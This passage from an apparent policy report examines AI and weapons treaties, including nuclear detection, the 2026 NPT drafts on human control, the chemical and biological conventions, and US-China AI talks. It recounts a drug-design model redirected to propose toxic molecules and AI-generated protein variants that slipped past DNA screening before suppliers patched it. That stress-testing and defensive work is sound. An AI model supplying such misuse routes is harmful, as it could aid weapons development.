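| 2 | 50 | 40 | −10 | 29 | −21 |
| 4 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 40 | −25 |
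| 6 | 65 | 83 | +18 | 53 | −12 |
| 8 | 80 | 93 | +13 | 65 | −15 |

If growth is fast, concealment overtakes detection late in the third year, but if growth is slow, detection stays ahead throughout. In the fast case, making the first improvement in detection two years earlier would delay the crossover by about 15 months, which fits Allison and Herzog's view that early investment can still change the outcome. They stress that nobody knows the value of r, and they offer the index as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast.

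Another weakness of the index is that it combines every kind of concealment into one number. Better design software would raise P even though it does nothing to hide an enrichment plant. A separate index for each stage would be more useful to an inspectorate, because inspectors can uncover a secret programme by detecting its most visible stage.

Changes in the balance between concealment and detection may also affect what governments try to do. Allison and Herzog use a distinction from the political scientist Vipin Narang between states that hedge by building up civilian skills without deciding on a bomb, states that hide a weapons programme, and states that sprint openly for a bomb. Better concealment would tempt some hedgers to hide. A sudden improvement in detection might lead a hider to give up, or to sprint before anyone could intervene. Better detection is still worth having, though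 it could make a crisis more urgent.

Another scholar, Alexander Montgomery, is less worried, because states have often struggled to absorb complex technology and their nuclear programmes have suffered for it. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in wide commercial use, so governments will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. The analogy is not strong, because hobbyists could practise openly with cheap drones and crash them as often as they liked, while a secret enrichment programme has to learn from expensive failures and hide them. Their broader point, that general-purpose AI spreads faster than specialised hardware, is more convincing, and models have improved a great deal since Allison and Herzog wrote in mid-2025.

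### AI in the inspectors' own work

The IAEA uses machine learning to support remote monitoring and inspections. According to Allison and Herzog, it also uses digital twins, computer models of real facilities that can show when a plant is not behaving as expected. Software can flag unusual events in camera footage, and drones can go where people cannot easily work. Allison and Herzog give no error rates or time savings for any of these uses, so it is hard to say how much AI has improved safeguards. By contrast, published tests have compared the CTBTO's seismic software with human analysts.

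A useful measurement of image-review software would report both the share of problems it catches and the share of normal pictures it wrongly flags. Suppose the cameras at a group of plants take a million pictures and ten of them show something wrong. Software that catches 95% of the bad pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would send reviewers about 10,000 pictures, cutting their work by 99%, a large benefit for an agency short of staff. But only nine or ten of the 10,000 would show a real problem, so a person would still have to check each one before anyone accused a government of cheating.

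Test results on ordinary footage may also overstate the software's performance, because a cheating state would try to defeat it. Allison and Herzog report that combining thermal images with AI has shown early promise, but that automatic detection remains difficult when states disguise their facilities.

The IAEA also cannot adopt new tools as quickly as a company can. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software may go unused for years while officials address concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrecy and check that the results are reliable. Some of this delay is necessary. An accused government will want to know how the software reached its result, and a mistaken accusation would damage the agency's reputation for neutrality. That reputation is part of the reason proposals for an international AI agency often take the IAEA as their model.

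### Human control in the conference drafts

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference ran from late April to 22 May in New York. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May.

That draft called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported the language, but that several wanted it to refer specifically to decisions to use the weapons, and several thought the draft did too little about AI in command systems. The Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that Viet's next draft named AI among the risks.

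*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists as supporters the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia argued that no government can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary.

| Draft | Date | Human control | AI |
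|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Over nuclear weapons at all times | Refers to emerging technologies |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Names AI as a risk |
| Rev. 2 | By 18 May | "Full and effective" control at all times | Seeks to reduce AI risks |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | No mention | Refers to "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Final draft | 22 May | No mention | No mention of AI in nuclear command |

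Some of the wording in the first two rows comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison that matches the passages the Arms Control Association quoted. It shows that the second draft also welcomed the nuclear powers' earlier statements on human control. Viet was asking these powers to repeat what most of them had already said. Biden and Xi, for example, had endorsed human control in 2024.

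Accounts differ slightly on when the language disappeared. Elbahtimy (2026) found in *One Day To Go* that Viet had removed the passage on human control from the draft of 21 May, leaving only a general phrase about emerging technologies. Rauf lists the AI language among the losses in the next day's final draft. Both may be right if Viet cut the main passage first and the remaining phrase afterwards.

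Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the AI language, and Sethi and Samudra also link the removal to Russia's objection. Russia's objection is probably the main reason, but Viet was also making cuts throughout the draft at the time, and a disputed sentence that no one strongly defended was easy to remove. Elbahtimy counts 93 operative paragraphs in the third draft and 45 in the fourth. In the same round, a call to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war became a call to "explore voluntary measures".

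Other language survived one state's strong opposition. The United States tried to remove support for the nuclear test ban treaty, but the treaty's many supporters kept a call for the nuclear powers to ratify it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The supporters of human control seem to have been less determined, or to have had a less established text to defend.

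Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for future negotiations. This may be true of Russia, but it is harder to believe of all five, since Russia is the only opponent named in the accounts and a government gains little in negotiations by offering a promise it has already made in public. Russia may simply have disliked other countries telling it how to run its command system. In either case, its refusal shows how reluctant a nuclear power can be to accept even a statement that would not have required it to give up any weapons.

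### A resolution by majority vote

The UN General Assembly had backed the same idea a few months earlier. In autumn 2025, its disarmament committee adopted a resolution from Mexico and other states to keep nuclear weapons under human control. This became resolution 80/23. Transcend Media Service (2025) describes its purpose as preventing AI from using the weapons in an unintended way.

The General Assembly decides by vote, so a state that opposes a resolution cannot stop the majority from adopting it, whereas a determined state can prevent agreement at the review conference. The different results therefore reflect these rules more than any change in opinion between autumn and spring.

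| | Resolution 80/23 | Review conference drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A majority of UN members | All participating NPT members, by consensus |
| Subject | AI in nuclear command | Human control, then also AI in nuclear command |
| Result | Adopted | Removed before the conference ended |
| Effect on nuclear powers | A recommendation | Would have been a political commitment |

On this report's scale of outcomes, the resolution counts as a statement. It can put pressure on the nuclear powers, but it does not bind them, and no inspectors check whether a person or a program would make the decision. The review conference produced no agreement on the subject. A consensus text would have been worth more than the resolution, because the nuclear powers would have had to accept it.

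The discussion has continued at UN talks in Geneva on military AI. Arms Control Today (2026) reports that many participants there again said that humans must make decisions about nuclear use, although most of the talks concerned conventional warfare.

### The dispute over Iran

Removing the AI language did not produce an agreement. On 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the final draft forward. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

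The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted that the draft criticize Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet called the sentence a very important reason for the impasse but said there were difficulties with other sections too.

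Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, also blames a deadlock over Iran. Chatham House agrees that Iran was the primary cause, but thinks that North Korea's weapons or the Russian-occupied nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine might have prevented agreement if Iran had not. It does not list AI as a possible obstacle. Viet had removed the passage on human control the day before he gave up on consensus, so that passage cannot have prevented agreement.

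AI was not the reason the conference failed. Russia objected separately to the language on human control, so the failure of that language cannot be attributed to Iran.

### Weapon design left out

Neither of the first two drafts mentioned using AI to design nuclear weapons. Their AI paragraphs covered human control, interference in communications and command, and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces. Elbahtimy, Rauf, and Flatoff and Kimball report no language on AI-assisted design in the later drafts either.

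The closest passage was about disarmament. According to the unofficial comparison, both early drafts regretted "the ongoing qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". This would cover a new warhead whether or not its designers used AI, but it criticized the nuclear powers without proposing to limit their research.

The first draft also said that safeguards should be evaluated regularly, "including in light of technological developments". That could have led to a discussion of AI and secret enrichment, but the comparison lists the sentence among those that Viet removed or reorganised in the second draft. The second draft did acknowledge that the IAEA has more work and limited money.

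Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. This is fair, especially on the use of AI in weapons design. The nuclear powers have an obvious reason not to raise that subject, because their own laboratories are doing the work. States without nuclear weapons have less reason to avoid it. Some may worry that a debate about AI and secret programmes would lead to stricter inspections for them and nothing new for the five powers. But most had probably not considered AI's role in design, since the public debate about AI and nuclear weapons is largely about who decides to fire. After the conference, Indonesia again warned about AI in nuclear command, according to Nik Wil's *Indonesia Calls For Stronger Nuclear Disarmament After NPT Talks End Without Consensus* (2026).

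The failed conference did not change the inspectors' legal powers, and safeguards agreements remain in force. But the failure may still affect how well safeguards work, because governments choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and many see safeguards as their half of a bargain that the nuclear powers are not keeping. Allison and Herzog, too, expect that detection may eventually not be enough without limits on the enabling technologies and efforts to reduce demand for nuclear weapons. AI may make a secret programme easier, but only for a government that wants one, and American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded sites in Iran could give some governments a reason to want one.

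## Machine-designed toxic agents and the chemical and biological weapons conventions

A government that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which IAEA inspectors can track. Chemical and biological weapons require no material that is as easy to track. Many of the ingredients and much of the equipment are also used in ordinary factories, and a germ can multiply from a tiny sample. A new design therefore matters more for these weapons than for nuclear ones, although somebody still has to make the agent and find a way to spread it.

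### Two bans by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban weapons by purpose, so they already cover undiscovered germs and molecules newly proposed by a computer program. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the Geneva talks, notes that the types and quantities of agents held must also fit the permitted purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small sample of a dangerous virus but would struggle to justify a large stock.

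| | Chemical convention | Biological convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| General ban on hostile purposes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of agents | Three | None |
| Inspectors | OPCW | None |
| Information from governments | Compulsory declarations | Annual reports, which many do not file |
| A newly designed agent | Banned, but often outside routine inspection | Banned, with no routine inspection |

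In November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, warning that mankind held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The United States destroyed its stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union. This was a real concession, but a smaller one than it appears, because American officials doubted that biological weapons were useful in war and the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme.

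Governments are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but nobody checks the reports. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 by December of that year, the sixth annual record in a row.

A ban on purposes also becomes harder to apply as more of the work moves onto computers. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) argues that treaties designed to ban weapons can fall short when the "weapon" is a chain of data, design software and experiments. The law probably still covers a design someone creates to harm people, since both conventions forbid development. But intent is hard to prove, because a drug company might have the same file.

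### Why lists fall behind

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists of chemicals determine much of what governments must declare and what inspectors visit. The first list covers chemicals with little use outside weapons, and the other two cover chemicals with wider civilian uses. Inspectors also visit some plants that make unlisted chemicals, but the system focuses mainly on chemicals already known to be dangerous.

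Novichok nerve agents show how slowly the lists can change. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and a Russian scientist revealed their existence in 1992, before the convention opened for signature, but the negotiators left them off the lists. CWC members added them in November 2019, the first time they had extended the lists, after an attack with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The general ban already made that attack illegal, even though Novichoks were not listed.

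Software can quickly propose new candidates for toxic agents. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment they had prepared for a Swiss conference on how new science affects the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The company normally used its software to find medicines and avoid poisons. To test how easily it could be misused, the group had the program favour predicted toxicity instead. It proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours.

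*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, reports that the results included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be more toxic. The group did not make or test any of them and withheld the operational details. The review sensibly notes that the experiment showed someone could easily redirect a drug-design program, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. The experiment also did not show that anyone could manufacture, store or spread them.

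The CWC's lists include whole families of chemicals, and a single entry can cover many variants, so a committee would not have to assess each of the 40,000 molecules separately. Doing so would take about 110 years at one molecule a day. Even if the committee had time, adding every prediction to a list would be a poor solution, because many of the molecules may be harmless or impossible to make, and publishing the rest would help people looking for poisons.

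The experiment became a standard example in debates about AI and weapons. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered American agencies to study whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. By then chatbots had become a larger worry, so it is unclear how much the experiment influenced the order. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The OPCW's response

The OPCW has mostly responded with study and training. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its scientific advisers later set up a temporary working group on the subject. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (2025), Chinese ambassador Shen Jian says China and the OPCW also held the organisation's first AI training workshop, in Shanghai.

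AI does not appear to have been prominent at the annual conference of the CWC's 193 parties in November 2026. The agenda in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* covers the budget, elections, the previous year's work and peaceful cooperation in chemistry. The conference was the first for Director-General Sabrina Dallafior, who took office in July.

None of this work gives inspectors access to design software, and such access would probably be of little use to them. An inspector who searched a drug company's computers would see its most valuable secrets and would probably find toxicity predictions, which drug companies need to make safe medicines. The OPCW can do more at the production stage, where a plant's equipment, purchases and waste may not match its stated business.

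### Checking orders for DNA

Biological designs can be checked earlier, because many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein. Companies use software to compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences. This list has the same weakness as the others if AI can design a protein that works like a dangerous one but has a sequence too different for the software to match.

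In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the screening software with companies that make DNA or screen orders for it. They used AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through. They then helped the suppliers improve the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

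The thousands of misses came from the whole set of variants, while the 97% covers only the most dangerous ones, so the two results can't be read as a simple before-and-after rate. The variants were also computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. The finding is still one of the more encouraging ones on AI and weapons, because researchers found a gap and narrowed it before anyone is known to have exploited it, and because suppliers can update their software far more quickly than governments can amend a treaty.

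The variants were all based on proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says it is harder to predict the dangers of synthetic proteins that nobody has created yet.

AI design has since advanced from proteins to whole viruses. In August 2026, *Science* published work by Samuel King and colleagues, who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked in the laboratory, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The viruses attack bacteria, not people, and might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. But the work shows that AI can design a functioning virus, which makes it harder to argue that the danger is confined to computer predictions.

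Lack of laboratory skill remains an obstacle for amateurs, though probably a shrinking one. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed a 2025 trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from chatbots, and found that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may do better, and a government with trained biologists would depend less on chatbots' advice.

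In November 2026, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire. Such rules may stop a terrorist who needs a supplier, but they would do little to stop a government that has its own DNA-making machines and can decide what to screen, so they cannot replace verification of the Biological Weapons Convention.

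### The 2001 refusal and the 2025 offer

During the 1990s, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In 2001, the United States rejected the draft, which ended the talks. President George W. Bush's administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose secrets from American defence laboratories and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the inspection needed to reassure a rival reveals more than a government is willing to show.

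The objection had some technical basis. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible because the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon.

The United States had begun to soften its position before AI became part of the discussion. In December 2022, a BWC review conference agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose topics included verification. The American statement, published by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, welcomed the agreement as a step forward.

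In a speech to the UN on 23 September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on The Trench by a researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, says the subject took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech and the White House published no plan.

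Trump's stated reason was risky laboratory research. He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", although its origin remains disputed, and said many countries were still doing dangerous work on man-made pathogens. He mentioned in passing that AI could be dangerous, but he proposed it as a way to detect violations and did not present AI-designed weapons as the threat.

Two days later, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant" and said Russia was ready to take part, but that it would be better to put the proposal in writing at an international level, according to TASS's *US President Trump’s initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant'*.

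China was less enthusiastic in public. The day after the speech, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's spokesman for his general view of it. His answer, recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025* (2025), covered Ukraine and the role of the UN but not biological weapons. A month later, Shen told a UN committee that a verification mechanism was the best way to ensure compliance and that China welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides". He called for a return to multilateral negotiations but did not endorse Trump's system.

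The United States did not follow up with a concrete proposal. It submitted no working paper to the December 2025 meetings in Geneva and held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question.

Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders. The Trench notes that he mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Most of his suggestions are useful, but they would help governments carry out the convention at home rather than check each other's compliance.

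### What an AI system could verify

Software could search scientific papers, purchases and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons programme. Suppose it examined 20,000 laboratories, ten of which were secretly working on weapons. If it detected 90% of those ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 209 laboratories, only nine of which were working on weapons.

A list of only 209 sites would greatly help an inspectorate, which could visit them all, but the BWC has no inspectors. Governments would be left to argue over accusations they could not settle, and each would probably trust the software only when it implicated another country.

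Acting on evidence gathered without an inspection can do harm. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to weapons production. Better software might have analyzed that evidence more carefully, but inspectors would have needed access to the plant to establish what it made. AI could therefore make inspections more efficient without removing the need for them, and inspections were the part of the proposed 2001 protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that the United States would not accept.

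### The working group on verification

The Geneva working group has spent four years on a package of measures. One part would create another group after the 2027 review conference to develop ways of verifying compliance. By February 2026, the members had agreed that this second group should exist, but not on what it should discuss. The American position has changed less than Trump's speech suggested.

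| Date | American position on verification |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Rejects the draft protocol |
| December 2022 | Accepts a working group with verification on its agenda |
| September 2025 | Trump offers an AI-based system |
| December 2025 | Holds an event on AI but submits no written proposal |
| February 2026 | Wants future verification talks to cover only the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them |
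| August 2026 | Raises questions about the phrase "legally-binding" |

The February proposal would have made verification narrower than many other members wanted. Some of them also want to verify that members keep the convention's promise of peaceful cooperation, which matters to developing countries that have trouble importing equipment. The phrase "legally-binding" matters more for inspections than the scope of verification does. Several delegations argue that voluntary verification cannot work, while others would combine binding and voluntary measures. The draft language came from the 2022 conference and referred only to "possible" binding measures, so accepting it would not have committed the United States to admit inspectors.

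CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August meeting by citing the new AI-designed viruses and warning that governance could fall behind. The same day, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. Meyer ended the session early and told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

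The pace improved later in the week, and delegates settled most of the remaining language on verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the share of text agreed at least informally had risen from about 60% at the start of the February session to 75% at its end. By late August it was 93.5%. These percentages are less reassuring than they look because every paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report by consensus.

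CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warning that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The last scheduled session runs for five days from 7 December 2026.

Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections, according to CBW Events. Russia blocked the agenda of the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025, less than three months after Peskov praised Trump's idea. It has also pressed the group to consider its proposal that countries report on their military laboratories abroad. That requirement would probably affect the United States most, whose work with laboratories in Ukraine has been a target of Russian disinformation.

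### Whether AI changed any government's position

The American offer comes closest. Fluegel called it a "meaningful rhetorical shift" and urged diplomats to use the opening even if the technical idea was weak. That was reasonable advice in December 2025, since an American president had publicly endorsed verification after more than two decades of resistance. A year later, The Trench's more sceptical reading has held up better. The United States has not proposed a system or withdrawn its 2001 objections, and it had already agreed to discuss verification almost three years before Trump's speech. On the scale of outcomes used for the earlier cases, the offer counts as a statement.

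China did not need to change its position, because in 2021 it was already urging the United States to allow new negotiations on a verification protocol, according to China Daily. This support commits it to little while American opposition makes an agreement unlikely, and Russia's praise committed Russia to nothing. Nobody has tested whether China would accept intrusive inspections itself.

Lewis thinks that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality", because the major powers do not share a sense of threat. He adds that these weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. His first point fits the evidence from Geneva, but the second is weaker. His claim that almost nobody has used biological weapons overlooks Japan's attacks on Chinese towns with plague and other diseases during the Second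 World War. The risk of infecting themselves may also deter governments more than terrorist groups.

Rivals share that risk, which might persuade them to cooperate. But nearly every government has already renounced biological weapons, so the main concession left is to give up secrecy, especially in defence laboratories and drug companies. Concern about AI has so far led to rules for companies that sell DNA, and a government can adopt such rules without trusting a rival or showing it anything. By early December 2026, none of the United States, Russia and China had offered to open its biodefence laboratories to foreign inspectors.

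## The summits of 2024 to 2026

While diplomats in Geneva argued over how to verify the ban on biological weapons, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia themselves discussed AI and nuclear weapons. The table shows where the main results of their meetings fall on the scale used for the earlier cases.

| Meeting | Main result on AI or nuclear weapons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement |
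| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability"; nothing on arsenals | Statement |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Communication channel, agreed but not yet known to be working |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should be involved in major military decisions that use AI | Statement |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nuclear war must never be fought; a promise of nuclear dialogue | Statement |

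None of these results limits a weapon or a research programme.

### The 2024 pledge

When Biden and Xi met in Peru, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two leaders also called for care in developing military AI.

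Xi changed China's public position in Lima, although Ford is mostly right to describe the pledge as low-hanging fruit. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries endorsed a text calling for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it (Fortune, 2024). According to GZERO Media, the White House had previously disclosed that China refused to reserve nuclear decisions for humans.

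The change may have been small. The Seoul text covered "all actions", which could include picking targets or interpreting a warning, while the Lima pledge covered only the decision to fire. A government could let software choose every target and still keep the pledge, as long as a person gave the order to fire. Biden gave up nothing by making the pledge, because it repeated long-standing American policy.

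Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the pledge with easing worries about automated launch decisions and showing that the major powers could agree on the subject. But the pledge did not revive nuclear talks between the United States and China, which had resumed briefly in November 2023 before China broke them off in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima. Shen Dingli, a scholar in Shanghai, said then that China wanted to avoid turmoil before Trump took over. That gave Xi a reason to accept an agreement that required little of China, whatever he thought about AI.

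### Contacts after New START

In February 2026, the month New START expired, an American delegation was due to meet Russian and Chinese officials one after the other in Geneva. China called its participation in reduction talks unreasonable, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Delegation Holds Back-to-Back Talks with Russia and China* (2026).

Little seems to have followed. In March, Thomas Countryman, chair of the board of the Arms Control Association, said that none of the three powers was taking active steps towards meaningful negotiations (The Star, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026). Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said in April that the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told Davenport (*Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*,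 2026) that they could not confirm a written proposal had arrived.

By September, Kimball (2026) judged in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either country. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association and wants far more from governments than most are ready to give, but the thin official record supports the criticism.

In November, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant. Russia risked little by saying this, since China's refusal meant that nobody would test the offer. The American and Russian contacts since February do not amount to an agreement on weapons, but older arrangements survive, including the risk-reduction centres that both countries run around the clock. According to ECFR, these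 centres helped reassure Russian leaders on 11 September 2001 that American forces were not preparing to attack them.

### Beijing and the meaning of stability

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and raised what he called "denuclearization". He wanted a pact to cap the number of warheads held by the United States, Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). On the flight home he reported "a very positive response" from Xi but added, "I don't want to say anybody committed." China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

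The two governments did share one phrase. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms-control specialists normally use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side could gain by striking first. Davenport finds that the Chinese version concerns politics and trade as much as the military balance. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because Washington could advertise deals and Beijing could advertise a doctrine. The phrase would be of little use to an arms-control negotiator until the two governments agreed on what it meant.

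### Unequal arsenals

China's main objection to a three-way treaty is that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The next table applies three simple rules to arsenals of 600 and 5,000 warheads.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | Who would give something up |
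|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current numbers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 600 | China loses its planned growth |
| Everyone cuts by 20% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 480 | All three, in proportion |
| Common cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | The United States and Russia lose 80% |

A freeze would leave China permanently with about an eighth of either rival's total, and the proportional cut would keep the same ratio. A common cap of 1,000 would treat the three equally, but it would not restrain China until its arsenal reached about the size the Pentagon expects by 2030. China therefore has a real reason to demand that the United States and Russia reduce first, although the demand also lets it keep building in the meantime. Its argument will weaken as its arsenal grows.

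A limit on launchers might be easier to accept. ECFR cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. But China would concede nothing by accepting a limit it would not reach anyway, and without inspections the limit could break down as soon as one side suspected cheating.

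Russian officials, by contrast, have pushed for any wider talks to include Britain and France, which are both nuclear-armed American allies. The British and French governments have resisted for much the same reason as China, because their arsenals are small. Including them would answer Russia's objection and might help persuade China, but two more governments would then have to agree. China has proposed that all five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Critics reply that nobody could enforce the promise.

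### Washington and the incident channel

Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced the first new arrangements on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, the administration's preferred name. It announces a US-China dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and adds that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026." The two governments also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents."

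Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue on AI in general and the emergency channel in an eight-point list of results. But InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

Those details would largely determine how useful the channel is. Suppose that an AI agent running on American servers breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that Beijing expects Washington to report 90% of accidents and to falsely report 30% of attacks as accidents. A report would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 25%. Silence would raise it to 87.5%, so a channel that nobody answers could be worse than no channel. If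 Beijing instead expected Washington to report 90% of attacks as accidents, it would learn nothing from a report.

Computer logs would make a false report harder to send, but they would also show a rival how American systems work. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections. Trump made his preference clear on 26 September, when he told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. He added, "I'm not looking to open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

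In terms of the two-state game described earlier, Trump valued the lead more than avoiding the shared hazard. A government with those priorities races no matter what its rival does. It can still want a channel, because a warning about a runaway program reduces the risk of mistaken retaliation without slowing anyone's research. The agreement is therefore compatible with Trump's remark, but only because the agreement requires no restraint.

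### What the dialogue produced by November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said on 10 November that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

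Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were good. The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result on CNBC: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

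If the leaders' conversation counts as the promised exchange, they met the deadline. The Korea Times had already interpreted the September announcement as referring to this meeting. There is no public sign that specialists met separately, that the two sides exchanged testing methods or that the incident channel opened. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

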